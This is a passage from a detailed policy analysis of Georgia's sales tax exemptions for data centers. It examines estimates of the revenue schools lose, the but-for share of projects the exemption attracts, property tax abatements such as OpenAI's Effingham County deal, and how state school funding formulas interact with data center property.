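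Good Jobs First argues that this secrecy violates Statement No. 77, an accounting rule that the group helped win and that the Governmental Accounting Standards Board issued in 2015. Governments that follow the board's standards must disclose revenue lost to tax abatements in the notes to their annual financial reports. The rule defines an abatement as an agreement in which a government forgoes tax and a company promises to do something in return. This definition can cover sales tax, so it is broader than the negotiated property tax abatements that Georgia's development authorities grant.

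The dispute is over what counts as an agreement. A state could argue that its legislature created a general exemption and that companies merely qualify for it. Georgia's data center exemption looks more like an agreement, because the owner promises to invest and create jobs and must repay the tax if it fails to do so. The case for calling the computer equipment exemption an agreement is weaker, because that exemption only requires a company to spend enough.

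If Good Jobs First is right, the rule applies to local governments that lose revenue through a state's agreement, including school districts that collect sales tax. A district would then report its lost E-SPLOST revenue in a note to its accounts. LeRoy and Tarczynska also recommended that states make companies report their savings, penalize those that don't, and publish each local government's loss every year. The published losses would provide the local part of the Georgia estimate, but not the schools' share of the lost state tax.

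### How the choice of forecast changes the school estimate

The table multiplies each forecast by 39.4%, the school share from the reconstruction of the October estimate. The last column assumes that every data center is in a district with an E-SPLOST.

| Forecast | State tax forgone | Schools' 39.4% share | E-SPLOST, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025, both exemptions, FY 2026 | $177 million | $70 million | $44 million |
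| University series as calendar years, FY 2027 | $693 million | $273 million | $173 million |
| University series as fiscal years, FY 2027 | $762 million | $300 million | $190 million |
| January 2026, both exemptions, FY 2027 | about $1.6 billion | about $630 million | about $400 million |

Good Jobs First therefore seems to have passed over a forecast that would have doubled its headline number. It had publicized the $2.5 billion figure in February, and its national report put Georgia's local losses for 2027 at $1.4 billion, more than twice the $645 million in the October report. It probably left out the higher forecast because the October report covers only the exemption written for data centers. That makes the report's input cautious, whatever the weaknesses of the school share.

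The higher forecast would support a claim of about $630 million only if the claim covered both exemptions and every company that uses them. Even then, someone would first need to explain the extra $1.1 billion in fiscal 2026.

A fall in construction would lower all of these figures, but not to zero. Under Griffin and Dunn's assumptions, data centers that exist by mid-2026 will buy $6.8 billion of replacement equipment in 2027, even if no company builds another data center in Georgia. The state tax on that equipment would be about $272 million, of which the schools' assumed share is $107 million.

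## Would the data centers have come anyway?

Georgia's forecasts of forgone revenue include tax on everything exempt data centers buy, even when their owners would have built in Tennessee without the exemption. If some companies came only because of the tax break, the real loss is smaller than forecast.

Suppose two companies each buy $1 billion of servers for new data centers near Atlanta. One would have built there anyway because of the power supply, so Georgia gives up $40 million in state tax on its servers. The other came only because of the exemption, so Georgia gives up nothing on its servers and gains some tax from the people who build and run the data center. A tax expenditure report would count $40 million for each company and put the cost at $80 million, more than twice the real loss.

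Economists use "but-for share" to mean the share of construction that would not have happened but for a tax break. In the example it is 50%. Justice and Shepherd acknowledged that whether Georgia forgoes the revenue depends on this share, which nobody can observe directly. They also said that Good Jobs First appeared to assume a share of zero in its 2025 national report. Good Jobs First later seems to have made the same assumption for Georgia's schools.

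### Where the first estimate of 90% came from

Researchers at the University of Georgia have given two very different answers. In 2022 Hardee and colleagues attributed 90% of data center activity in Georgia to the exemption. In their summary of the study, state auditors presented this figure as the researchers' own estimate, but the researchers had taken it from Virginia.

JLARC, the commission that reviews state programs for Virginia's legislature, evaluated the state's data center tax exemption in *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019). The report estimated that the exemption had saved data centers about $400 million, equal to 21% of their operating costs over 20 years. It then applied a scale by the economist Timothy Bartik that estimates how much activity an incentive causes, based on the incentive's size relative to a company's costs. On that scale, an incentive this large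 could account for "up to 90 percent" of the activity.

JLARC warned that this calculation considered only costs, though other factors also affect where companies build. JLARC still used 90% to estimate the exemption's effect on jobs and income. Hardee and colleagues then applied 90%, an upper limit for Virginia, to Georgia. They found some support in interviews with consultants, who said tax incentives may not "seal the deal" for a project but a lack of them can "kill the deal".

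### How the researchers arrived at 30%

For the 2025 study, Justice and Shepherd could combine the state's information on 34 data centers with a database from Aterio, a real estate data company. The database covers data centers in all 50 states, including those under construction or only announced.

The researchers measured data center activity by employment, which they estimated from each building's floor space and the number of workers per thousand square feet in the Georgia applications.

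The effect of a tax exemption is hard to separate from everything else that attracts data centers. Comparing states with and without an exemption would be misleading. Virginia has one and is the world's largest data center market, but northern Virginia had internet exchanges and government customers long before the first exemption in 2008. Comparing one state before and after a change in its law wouldn't isolate the effect either, because other things change at the same time. JLARC found that data center investment in Virginia grew as the state widened its exemption, but cloud computing was also growing in those years.

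Justice and Shepherd used a fixed effects regression, a statistical method that follows the same states over several years. They did not publish their equation, but a standard version looks like this:

*Activity in a state in a given year = the state's own baseline + that year's nationwide change + the effect of an exemption + the effects of other measured factors + an unexplained remainder*

The baseline accounts for a state's fixed features, such as its location and climate. The nationwide term accounts for changes that affect every state at once, such as growing demand for cloud computing. Researchers can then estimate whether activity grew more in states after they introduced an exemption than in states whose laws stayed the same.

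The other measured factors, or controls, were commercial and industrial electricity rates, the availability of local labor, and average wages in data processing and web hosting. A state might adopt an exemption in the same years that its electricity becomes cheaper than its neighbors'. Without a control for power prices, data centers that came for the electricity would be counted as an effect of the exemption.

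Justice and Shepherd concluded that 30% of Georgia's data center activity was due to the exemption and that the other 70% would probably have happened without it. They partly attributed the difference from the 2022 figure to competition from other states and to the growth of Atlanta's market, which develops trained construction crews and suppliers that attract more projects. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody had measured how much of Georgia's activity was due to the exemption in 2022, so the two studies don't show that the share fell.

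### How reliable is the 30%?

The 30% figure is better evidence than the 90% figure because it comes from data on real data centers in Georgia and elsewhere. But the researchers published little more than the result. They did not report the years the model covers, the size of each factor's effect, or a margin of error.

The study's most serious omission is a margin of error. The estimate would be good enough for most budget decisions if the true share were almost certainly between 25% and 35%, but of little use to lawmakers if it could be anywhere from 5% to 55%. Outside researchers can't easily check how precise the estimate is, because Aterio's database is proprietary and individual tax records are confidential.

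The 30% could be too high because fixed effects account only for what stays constant, and Atlanta changed considerably after 2018. If local suppliers multiplied or counties offered more generous property tax deals in the same years, the estimate of the exemption's effect could include the growth they caused. The estimate could also be too high if lawmakers create exemptions because a company is already interested. Virginia, for example, wrote its 2008 law to attract one particular data center.

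Other weaknesses could make the 30% estimate too low. Two data centers with the same floor space and staff can hold equipment of very different value. If the exemption mainly attracted centers with the most expensive equipment, it could be responsible for 30% of the jobs but a much larger share of the exempt purchases. The 30% also appears to cover all data centers in Georgia, including some that never used the exemption. If so, the share would be higher among the centers that used it.

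In *Tax Expenditure Evaluation*, a companion study for Minnesota, Justice and Shepherd (2025) used the same kind of model and found that the state's but-for share fell from 50% in 2013 to 24% in 2024 as other states competed harder. For Georgia, they applied 30% to every year from 2018 to 2030. If Georgia's share is falling too, 30% may be too high for the years when the exemption costs most.

The Minnesota study also explains why the researchers did not use the synthetic control method, a popular alternative that combines several other states into an artificial version of the state in question, then compares the two after the law changes. The researchers had doubts about the method's validity in this case and about the available data. The choice may have been sensible, but it left them without a second method to check the result.

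The 30% share is a rough estimate, but it is the best available for Georgia. Any figure for the loss should therefore show how the loss would change if the share were higher or lower.

### What Georgia really lost in 2025

Justice and Shepherd count $41.5 million in new state tax from the activity that the exemption caused. Construction and equipment accounted for $34.6 million of this, and running the data centers accounted for $6.9 million. They subtract the new tax from the $474.2 million in state tax forgone in 2025, which leaves a net loss of $432.6 million. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported the net loss as the amount of tax waived.

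The subtraction applies the 30% only to the gains. The researchers credited the exemption with just 30% of the new tax revenue from data centers, but they counted all of the exempted tax as lost. By their own finding, 30% of those purchases would not have taken place in Georgia. Applying the share to both sides gives a smaller loss:

| 2025 | Published calculation | With the 30% share on both sides |
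|---|---|---|
| State tax lost | $474.2 million | $331.9 million |
| New state tax | $41.5 million | $41.5 million |
| Net loss | $432.6 million | $290.4 million |

The same adjustment reduces the estimated loss to schools in fiscal 2027 from $300 million to $210 million. Subtracting schools' assumed 39.4% share of the new state tax lowers that to about $187 million. The adjustment also reduces the most that districts could lose in E-SPLOST revenue from $190 million to $133 million.

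These calculations assume that 30% of the jobs means 30% of the purchases. They also show how large the but-for share would have to be for the exemption to pay for itself. If 30% of the activity brought in $41.5 million, all of it would bring in about $138.5 million. The state breaks even when the tax it loses on centers that would have come anyway equals the tax it gains from the others:

*(1 − share) × $474.2 million = share × $138.5 million*

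The answer is about 77%. On the forecasts for fiscal 2027 it is 79%.

| But-for share | State tax lost, 2025 | New state tax, 2025 | Net result, 2025 | $300 million school loss becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $474 million | none | −$474 million | $300 million |
| 2% | $465 million | $3 million | −$462 million | $294 million |
| 25% | $356 million | $35 million | −$321 million | $225 million |
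| 30% | $332 million | $42 million | −$290 million | $210 million |
| 50% | $237 million | $69 million | −$168 million | $150 million |
| 77% | $109 million | $107 million | about zero | $69 million |
| 90% | $47 million | $125 million | +$77 million | $30 million |

The last column shows only the effect on exempted tax and leaves out schools' share of any new revenue.

Georgia would have made money on the exemption if 90% of the data centers came only because of it, the share from the 2022 study. Hardee and colleagues forecast a loss because they too counted all of the exempted tax as lost. They expected the state to forgo $50.2 million in 2025 and get $14.8 million back. At the 90% share, the state would have lost only $5.0 million in tax and come out nearly $10 million ahead.

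### Economic growth and public revenue

The same study also contains a result more favorable to the exemption. Justice and Shepherd estimated that between 2018 and 2030 each dollar of forgone tax would bring $2.86 in value added, compared with about $1.32 if the state collected the dollar and spent it on public services.

Value added is an activity's contribution to the state's gross domestic product. It includes wages, business owners' income, income from property, and certain business taxes. Most of it goes to workers and companies, and the state receives only what it collects in tax. In 2025 the exemption produced about $1.33 billion in value added, and the $41.5 million in new state tax equaled about 3% of that. The state got back about 9 cents for each dollar it exempted, and schools would have had to share that money with the rest of the budget.

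The researchers calculated value added with IMPLAN, a widely used model of how spending moves through an economy. They started with an estimated $3.3 billion of data center construction spending in 2025. The model then added the business this created for suppliers and the money that workers spent in shops and restaurants. Servers, the main thing the exemption covers, contributed little because most come from overseas. Finally, the researchers kept 30% of the total.

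Models of this kind generally assume that the workers and materials would otherwise have been idle. In a busy construction market, some of the electricians would have worked on other projects, so the state's gain is probably smaller than the model's estimate.

The two figures also have different denominators. The researchers divided the exemption's value added by the forgone tax net of new tax revenue, but divided the value added from public spending by the full forgone tax. Using the full amount for both lowers the exemption's figure from $2.86 to about $2.63.

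A larger problem inflates the estimated benefit of public spending. The researchers assumed that the state could have collected and spent all $474.2 million in 2025, but their own but-for share implies only $332 million. Spending that smaller sum would have produced about $437 million in value added, a third of what the exemption produced. On these figures, the exemption adds more to the economy than public spending whenever the but-for share is above about 12%.

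A lawmaker who mainly wants a larger economy could therefore accept the 30% estimate and still support the exemption. But the same estimate means the state has less to spend. In the public spending scenario, the researchers assigned 42 cents of each state tax dollar to pre-K through 12th grade education, based on a 2021 budget. That is close to the 39.4% share that would explain the $300 million estimate, which makes its reconstruction somewhat more believable.

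The growth figures also depend on continued construction. In Minnesota, Justice and Shepherd found only $0.98 of value added per dollar forgone, compared with $1.19 from public spending. Construction there peaked in 2013, and no new data center qualified after 2020, but existing centers kept using the exemption. Georgia's $2.86 is based on the assumption that companies keep building at the current pace through 2030. If they stopped, most of the added growth would end with the construction work, while the state would keep exempting replacement servers.

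### The January 2026 correction

The state auditors first released their summary of the Georgia study on Christmas Eve 2025. In it, they credited the exemption with 28,350 construction-related jobs and 5,471 jobs from data center operations. In January they cut these figures by more than two-thirds, according to GPB, Georgia's public broadcaster.

| Attributed to the exemption, 2025 | December summary | January correction |
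|---|---|---|
| Construction-related jobs | 28,350 | 8,505 |
| Value added from construction | $3.4 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Operations-related jobs | 5,471 | 1,641 |
| Value added from operations | $823 million | $247 million |

The auditors did not explain the error, but each corrected figure is 30% of the original. They had evidently credited the exemption with all data center activity in Georgia, including the 70% that would have happened anyway.

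GPB noted that the tables in the university's report still had the old numbers. Those tables measure the effect of all data centers in the state, so they did not need the same correction. Justice and Shepherd had already applied the 30% share when they calculated the $2.86, and that figure did not change.

Even the corrected job numbers include jobs at suppliers and at businesses where workers spend their wages. The data centers themselves employed an estimated 1,873 people in 2025. This figure includes jobs at centers that would have come without the tax breaks. The construction jobs end when the building is finished.

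The auditors' revised summary puts the cost at $42,646 per job, which is the published net loss divided by all 10,146 jobs. The cost would be about $28,600 per job if the share of data center activity caused by the tax break were applied to both the exempted tax and the revenue gained. The summary also puts the state's fiscal return at 4%, although its own figures show that the state recovered about 9% of the exempted tax.

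### How much does tax matter to a data center?

Research on other incentives generally finds a smaller effect than 30%. Bartik (2018), in *"But For" Percentages for Economic Development Incentives*, reviewed 34 estimates from 30 studies for the Upjohn Institute, an employment research group. He concluded that typical incentives probably change the decisions of 2% to 25% of the companies that receive them, and found that many studies tend to overestimate the effect. If Georgia's exemption worked like a typical incentive, the $300 million school estimate would fall only to between $225 million and $294 million.

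Data centers may respond more strongly to tax breaks than other companies do because they buy, and regularly replace, so much taxable equipment. Bartik's own work supports this argument, since the scale JLARC took from him predicts a larger effect when an incentive covers more of a company's costs.

Companies usually consider tax incentives only once they have a short list of sites. According to Justice and Shepherd, they first rule out places prone to natural disasters, then look for roads, water, fiber lines and, above all, cheap and reliable electricity. Power accounts for about three-quarters of a typical data center's operating expenses. Hardee and colleagues cited a survey by the builder Mortenson in which only 3% of data center owners ranked tax credits and local incentives as the most important factor.

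A factor that ranks low overall can still decide between two otherwise equal sites. Data center representatives in Virginia told JLARC that the exemption had been the deciding factor when other costs were similar, and they placed incentives among their top four considerations. Their companies benefit from the exemption, so they had a reason to emphasize it, but they also know best how they made the decision.

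Apple's choice of a data center site in 2009 shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a tax break changed a company's decision. North Carolina seemed to be the favorite until Apple indicated that it preferred Virginia. North Carolina's legislature quickly passed a tax break worth an estimated $300 million over three decades, and Apple built there. The tax break may have won the project, or Apple may have intended to choose North Carolina all along and used Virginia to get a better deal.

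An effect above Bartik's usual range is therefore plausible for data centers. But for Georgia's exemption to pay for itself in state revenue, the effect would have to be three times the top of his range, which is much harder to believe. Only JLARC's upper limit for Virginia is that high.

### Competition between states

Industry leaders argue that Georgia needs to offer tax breaks because other states do. Pete Merin, who runs the Atlanta data center developer T5, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that such incentives are "just table stakes". Raul Martynek of the developer DataBank said that if a state rejects incentives and stops adding power, "we'll go somewhere else."

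Data center developers have many other places to build, since at least 37 states offer some kind of incentive, including all five that border Georgia. Alabama's can last 30 years, and North Carolina's has no end date. Virginia's 2025 budget legislation extended its exemption from 2035 to 2050. Florida narrowed its exemption in 2025 to centers of at least 100 megawatts, but the largest projects can still qualify. The National Taxpayers Union, which argues for keeping these exemptions, points out that most states exempt data center equipment from sales tax.

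The university researchers expect competition to weaken the exemption's effect, because a tax break attracts fewer companies when neighboring states offer the same one. Industry leaders say competition makes the exemption more necessary. They disagree partly because they are considering different changes. A state gains little advantage by adding an exemption its neighbors already offer, but it becomes more expensive than all of them if it drops the exemption.

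The regression is better suited to estimating the effect of adding an exemption than of ending one, because most states have added exemptions and few have withdrawn them, leaving little evidence of what happens when a state does. Georgia could lose more than 30% of new construction if it ended its exemption while its neighbors kept theirs.

That risk may be shrinking. PBS Wisconsin reported that 44 of the 45 data center bills introduced in state legislatures in 2021 and 2022 offered incentives. In 2026, only 61 of 262 bills dealt with incentives, and some states, including Minnesota, have cut back their exemptions. Ohio's governor has imposed a moratorium, and Virginia's legislature ended its 2026 regular session without a budget because of a dispute over the state's exemption. If other states tax data centers too, companies will have less reason to avoid Georgia.

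Owners of existing data centers have already paid for buildings and power connections that they can't move. Without the exemptions, they could replace servers less often or put new ones in another state, and Justice and Shepherd warn that an unpredictable tax policy could discourage long-term investment. But most would probably keep buying equipment for the sites they have. If lawmakers ended both exemptions, the tax on replacement equipment, about $272 million in 2027, would therefore be more certain than tax from data centers that companies have not yet built.

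## Property tax records: what schools gain from data centers

Georgia's sales tax exemptions do not reduce property taxes, and data centers owe a lot of them. This is the best counterargument to the Good Jobs First estimate. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that every developer promises new tax revenue when pitching a project. Lynn McKee, who directs Georgia State University's commercial real estate program, told the newspaper that data centers "are not job generators" but "real estate tax generators."

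Data centers appeal to schools partly because they create few jobs and so bring few children into the district. Justice and Shepherd found that a data center almost always has fewer than 100 workers and more often fewer than 50. If each of 50 workers brought one child into the district, teaching those children would cost about $950,000 a year, at Georgia's average of $19,000 per student. Homes with the same taxable value would bring far more children. A large data center complex is worth as much as 5,700 houses at $400,000 each. If every second house had one student, the district would have 2,850 more children to teach, at a cost of about $54 million a year.

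### What a typical complex pays

Justice and Shepherd obtained records for four large projects in metropolitan Atlanta, which together have nine buildings and $6.5 billion of investment. To avoid revealing any single deal, they combined the four into one representative complex with three buildings and a market value of $2.28 billion. Servers and other electrical equipment make up almost four-fifths of that value.

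Georgia taxes property on 40% of its market value, and the combined local rate in the sample averaged 36.8 mills. The complex would therefore owe $33.6 million a year. Local authorities abated 17.3% of that, or about $5.8 million, and collected the other $27.8 million.

The study does not give the schools' share, but it can be calculated using an actual school tax rate. Effingham County's school board, for example, set a rate of 18.018 mills in 2026 before lowering it further.

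| Part of the complex | Market value | Taxable value (40%) | School tax at 18.018 mills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | $26 million | $10 million | $0.2 million |
| Buildings | $452 million | $181 million | $3.3 million |
| Servers and electrical equipment | $1,805 million | $722 million | $13.0 million |
| Total | $2,283 million | $913 million | $16.5 million |

The average abatement would reduce the schools' $16.5 million to $13.6 million. That estimate may be a little low, because Young and Kanso found that schools receive about 56% of all property tax in Georgia, and 56% of the $27.8 million would be $15.6 million.

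The abatement share is less certain than the tax rate. Justice and Shepherd wrote that reliable data on local deals is hard to get, and four projects are a small sample. Two other deals were more generous. Fulton County's development authority gave a Microsoft project in Union City a $75 million tax break and expected local governments to still collect $198 million, so it abated about 27% of the tax. OpenAI's abatement in Effingham is 50%.

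### Property tax against the E-SPLOST

A full set of equipment for the typical complex costs $1.81 billion, on which a one-cent E-SPLOST would raise $18.1 million. That is more than the schools' annual property tax of $13.6 million, but the district would collect the E-SPLOST only when the owner buys equipment. Owners replace equipment every three to five years, so the forgone E-SPLOST averages between $3.6 million and $6.0 million a year, which is less than the property tax.

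This comparison overstates what schools gain from the property tax, because equipment loses taxable value as it ages. At 18.018 mills, schools collect 72 cents on $100 of new servers in the first year. If the taxable value then fell by a fifth of the purchase price each year, they would collect $2.16 over five years. The E-SPLOST would bring in $1 on the same servers. With a 50% abatement, the property tax would bring in $1.08, or 86 cents if the owner replaced the servers after three years.

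The one-fifth rate is an illustration, and assessors may write equipment down faster or more slowly. Either way, a district's revenue from a data center depends on the owner continuing to buy new equipment. A district that hires teachers based on a center's first tax bill could be short of money a few years later if the owner puts off an upgrade.

Property tax is more useful to schools than E-SPLOST revenue while it lasts, because E-SPLOST revenue can't pay salaries. PILOTs, the agreed payments that replace property tax, can also pay salaries. In Bulloch County, industrial companies' PILOTs brought the schools $1.9 million for 2025, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Otherwise tax-abated industries remit $2.46M for Bulloch schools and fire department*. School board members informally agreed to spend about half of it on extending a $2,000 pay supplement to employees the state's supplement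 left out.

### How development authorities grant abatements

Georgia's development authorities are public bodies that recruit companies. They usually reduce a company's property tax by becoming the legal owner of its property, an arrangement called bonds for title. The authority issues bonds, which the company normally buys itself, and uses the proceeds to acquire the land, buildings and equipment. It then leases them back to the company.

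Little money changes hands, because the company pays rent to the authority and gets it back as payments on the bonds. But the tax bill changes because a development authority's property is exempt from property tax. The company pays tax only on its interest as a tenant, or makes a payment in lieu of taxes (PILOT). When the lease ends, the company takes back the title for a small sum and starts paying the full tax.

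Effingham County's *Intergovernmental Agreement* (2024), a draft contract between the county, its development authority and its school district, defines a PILOT agreement as a lease of this kind. The draft divides the payments in proportion to tax rates, so a school district that levies 16 of a property's 32 mills would get half.

The draft also shows how little control a school board can have. The district agrees in advance that the authority may negotiate abatements, and it gives up any other claim to the revenue. The authority needs every party's consent to divide a payment differently, so the school board can veto changes to its share of the payment but cannot veto the size of the discount.

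The Effingham County Industrial Development Authority included school district leaders and board members in talks about OpenAI's project because the project would affect school funding, a district spokeswoman told The 74. In the authority's announcement, *Effingham County Leaders Announce Landmark OpenAI Data Center Investment*, Superintendent Yancy Ford thanked the authority and the county for "inviting the school district to collaborate," which suggests that the district had no right to take part.

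The public had even less influence, and parents had no chance to object before the authority approved the abatement. The authority had signed a nondisclosure agreement with OpenAI, according to the Statesboro Herald's *How OpenAI project moved forward without public input*, and about three-quarters of the companies the authority works with require one.

### How the state takes back part of the gain

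A district that gains property tax loses some state money, because Georgia gives less to districts with more property to tax. The main adjustment is the local five mill share. The state works out what five mills would raise on the district's taxable property and subtracts that amount from the district's QBE funding.

The typical complex adds $913 million of taxable value, and five mills on that is $4.6 million a year. After subtracting that amount, a district that collects $13.6 million from the complex would be $9.0 million better off.

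The size of the subtraction depends on how the state counts abated property. If the state counted only the 82.7% of the value that the district effectively taxes, the subtraction would be $3.8 million. If it didn't count property under a PILOT at all, the district would keep the full $13.6 million. It is unclear which treatment applies to data centers that a development authority owns on paper, and for a project the size of OpenAI's, the difference is millions of dollars a year.

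Districts can lose much more of the gain through reduced equalization grants. These grants go to districts whose property wealth per student is below a benchmark, which Young and Kanso describe as the state average after removing the top and bottom 5% of districts. Georgia once brought poorer districts up to the 90th percentile, but it lowered the benchmark to the 75th percentile in 2000 and to its present level after the Great Recession. With a lower benchmark, a district needs less new property to lose its grant entirely.

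In a simplified version of the formula, the state fills the whole gap between the district and the benchmark for each mill above the first five. A district that levies 18.018 mills has about 13 mills above that threshold. If it is still below the benchmark after the complex opens, its grant falls by $11.9 million (13 mills on $913 million).

| Yearly effect of the typical complex | District with no equalization grant | District that still gets a grant |
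|---|---|---|
| School property tax after abatement | +$13.6 million | +$13.6 million |
| Local five mill share | −$4.6 million | −$4.6 million |
| Equalization grant | none | up to −$11.9 million |
| Left for the district | +$9.0 million | as little as −$2.9 million |

The loss in the last column is a worst case, in which the state would reduce its funding as if the district taxed the complex in full, even though the development authority had waived part of the tax. A poor district has good reason to ask, before supporting an abatement, how the state will count the data center.

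In 2022, lawmakers set lower job and investment thresholds for small counties, which encourages companies to build in rural areas. Schools in rural areas with little property to tax may keep the smallest share of what a data center pays.

### Effingham County's agreement with OpenAI

By 2032, OpenAI will pay the Effingham schools $39 million a year, up from $3.5 million in 2027, and the county $27 million, The Daily Signal reported. Two mills would raise about $8.6 million in the county next year, according to the Effingham Herald's *OpenAI land sale could bring $38.6M in Effingham tax relief*. At that yield per mill, the school district's current tax rate brings in roughly $71 million, so the 2032 payment to the schools would increase that revenue by more than half.

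In July 2026, the development authority approved a 15-year, 50% property tax abatement for OpenAI. It first tied the company's payments to that year's tax rates, then fixed the rate at 32 mills in August because local governments were about to lower theirs. The Effingham Herald's *Effingham Industrial Authority Approves OpenAI Tax Relief, $90M Deal* (2026) reported that the schools' share would be based on 18.018 mills, while other property owners pay 16.45. County officials presented the payment schedule two days before the authority fixed the rate, so the amounts in it may have changed.

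Authority officials said the deal would bring the county and schools more revenue than they would get without the abatement, according to the Statesboro Herald's *OpenAI Plans $20B Data Center in Effingham County*. That is hard to believe if the alternative is OpenAI paying in full. Half of 32 mills is 16, so a data center without an abatement would pay more unless the combined local rate fell below 16 mills, and the school rate alone is now higher than that.

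The 2032 payment implies that the project would have a market value of about $10.8 billion by then, roughly half the announced $20 billion. Unfinished phases and aging equipment could account for the difference. Without the abatement, the schools would collect about $71 million on that value at their current rate, instead of $39 million. But OpenAI might not have come to Effingham without the abatement, and Justice and Shepherd did not have enough data to estimate how many projects local abatements attract.

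The five mill share could also reduce the gain considerably:

| How the state counts the project in 2032 | Subtracted from QBE funding | Left of the $39 million |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | none | $39 million |
| At half its value | $10.8 million | $28 million |
| At its full value | $21.6 million | $17 million |

Even in the last case the schools would gain, as long as the district did not also lose a large equalization grant.

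The first money from the project is going mostly to taxpayers. The development authority gained about $350 million from selling the land to OpenAI's affiliate, and it will transfer $30 million a year for three years to the county and the schools. The schools get about $9 million a year, according to the Effingham Herald's *Effingham County approves 6-mill property tax cut* (2026), and the district has used this year's money to lower its tax rate from 18.45 mills in 2025 to 16.45. That cut costs the district about $8.6 million, leaving about $400,000 of the $9 million for anything else. But the district had already planned to lower its rate to 18.018 mills, and compared with that plan it is about $2.3 million ahead.

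The land money stops after three years, but OpenAI's yearly payments should be larger by then. In a statement from the Effingham County Industrial Development Authority (2026), Ford said the tax relief would still protect the resources the schools need. He has also said the project will pay for higher salaries, which it can do only if the school board keeps some of the new revenue instead of using it all to cut taxes.

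OpenAI is also paying for school lunches for every student in the district, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Site plan for giant OpenAI data center approved on Georgia coast* (2026). County commissioners approved a preliminary site plan in November, and construction is due to start in early 2027. Opponents have filed three lawsuits, one alleging conspiracy and racketeering. If the suits delay construction, the payments that depend on finished buildings and installed servers could arrive late.

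### Microsoft, Fulton County and Newton County

Microsoft is working with Fulton and Douglas counties to end its property tax break agreements for data centers in East Point, Palmetto and Douglasville, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Microsoft works to unwind tax breaks for its metro Atlanta data centers*. The Palmetto agreement was worth an estimated $14.6 million over ten years and the East Point one $17.1 million. The value of the Douglas County agreement isn't public.

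Local schools would receive a little over half of any extra tax, if the statewide split applies. The amount is likely to be modest, because the agreements are partway through their ten years. The newspaper expected Microsoft to pay several million dollars more in all. Microsoft also leases a lot of space in data centers owned by other companies, whose tax breaks will continue.

Bridget Thorne, a Fulton County commissioner, said Microsoft had given back its abatement because the state's incentives were good enough. This is plausible because the state tax break is much larger. The Palmetto and East Point agreements together were worth $31.7 million over a decade, while the state's sales tax exemption saves a company about $75 million on a $1 billion purchase of servers at average rates. Microsoft can give up its local abatements and still use the exemption, which reduces E-SPLOST revenue.

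Ending an abatement helps schools only if assessors value the property correctly, and critics say Fulton County often undervalues large commercial buildings. Julian Bene, a former board member of Atlanta's development authority, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that data centers there were "clearly coming in assessed at a tiny fraction" of their worth. The county assessor's office has denied undervaluing commercial property.

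Bene's main concern was the equipment inside data centers. If assessors counted only the land and buildings of the typical complex, the schools' tax before any abatement would fall from $16.5 million to $3.4 million. That error would cost a district far more than the average abatement does. No published audit has settled the dispute, so it is not clear that Fulton's schools are losing money this way.

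In Newton County, east of Atlanta, officials expect a windfall from an Amazon complex under development in Covington. Mayor Fleeta Baggett has said it could allow the city to eliminate its property tax for homeowners. Schools levy a separate property tax, so eliminating the city's tax would not change school revenue.

If Amazon's complex is of typical size, it could bring Newton's schools $13.6 million a year at Effingham's school tax rate and the average abatement. That is almost four times the $3.6 million loss that Good Jobs First estimated for the district. Newton's own tax rate and any deal with Amazon would change the $13.6 million figure.

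### The 2026 property tax law

Georgia's new property tax law, Senate Bill 33, limits growth in the taxable value of a primary residence to the rate of inflation. Governor Kemp signed it on May 11, 2026. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgians could see income, property tax relief in coming months* (2026) had explained the inflation limit in April, but the newspaper's story about the Good Jobs First estimate described the law too broadly, as a cap on how much school districts can collect.

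An earlier House bill contained a levy cap, which limits total collections. The Senate voted that bill down on the last day of the session, and the final law left out the levy cap, according to *2026 Property Tax Reform in Review* (2026), a Peach Pundit post by an employee of Americans for Prosperity, which wanted the cap. The Georgia Municipal Association also told cities in its *2026 Legislative Report* (2026) that the law did not cap their property tax revenue.

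The limit on home values dates from 2024, but at first school districts could opt out, and 68% of them did. The new law ends that choice, according to a summary from ACCG (2026), which represents Georgia's county governments. If home values rise by 6% in a year when inflation is 3%, a district can now tax only half of the increase. Residential property brings Georgia's schools about $6.7 billion a year, so losing three percentage points of growth would cost them up to $200 million in the first year unless districts raised their tax rates.

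Under the law, a district can still tax a new data center complex on its full assessed value, and it can tax later additions too. Data centers are therefore more attractive to school boards, since commercial property is now one of the few parts of the tax base that can grow faster than inflation. Abatements are also more costly, because a district that loses revenue on a data center can no longer count on rising home values to replace it. Kanso's warning that the law and the tax breaks compound each other therefore holds, even though the law is narrower than a cap on collections.

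A levy cap could have been worse for districts with data centers. If the cap had covered revenue from new construction, districts might have had to lower their tax rates as the centers added to the tax base, and schools would have kept little of the gain.

The law also changes the state funding formula. According to its title in the text passed by the Georgia General Assembly, the law excludes certain exempt amounts from the property total used to calculate the local five mill share and equalization grants. If those amounts include the newly exempt growth in home values, the state will not reduce a district's funding as if the district could tax that growth.

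The whole law may still fail in court. Lawmakers put the property tax plan into a Senate bill about hemp. Scott Holcomb, a Democratic representative and lawyer, argues that this makes the law unconstitutional because revenue bills must start in the House (Nolin, 2026, *Kemp approves property tax relief for Georgia homeowners*).

### Which districts gain and which lose

A district with a data center usually collects more property tax than it would from empty land. But Good Jobs First estimated the cost of the sales tax exemption, and property tax offsets that cost only if the exemption brought the data center to Georgia. If the center would have come anyway, the schools would have collected the same property tax without the exemption, plus the E-SPLOST sales tax.

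The table applies this to three districts with 20,000 students each, about the size of Newton's. The first two each have one typical complex. All three lose about $124 per student in state money, which is their share of the $210 million left after subtracting the 30% but-for share from the $300 million estimate.

| Yearly effect of the exemption | The exemption attracted the center | The center would have come anyway | No data center |
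|---|---|---|---|
| Property tax, after the five mill share | +$9.0 million | none | none |
| E-SPLOST | none | −$3.6 million to −$6.0 million | none |
| Share of lost state tax | −$2.5 million | −$2.5 million | −$2.5 million |
| Net effect | +$6.5 million | −$6.1 million to −$8.5 million | −$2.5 million |

The figures are based on the assumptions that the equipment keeps its value, that the whole complex counts toward the five-mill share, and that the district gets no equalization grant. They also don't include the small amount of tax schools gain from a center's other spending.

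A school board can't be sure whether its data center came because of the exemption. Justice and Shepherd estimate a 30% chance that the average center did. At those odds, the expected effect on a host district's local revenue is between a gain of $0.2 million and a loss of $1.5 million a year. The chance needed for local revenue to break even is between 29% and 40%, depending on how often the owner replaces its equipment. The state breaks even only if about 77% of centers came because of the exemption, so the exemption is a much better bet for a host district than for the state treasury.

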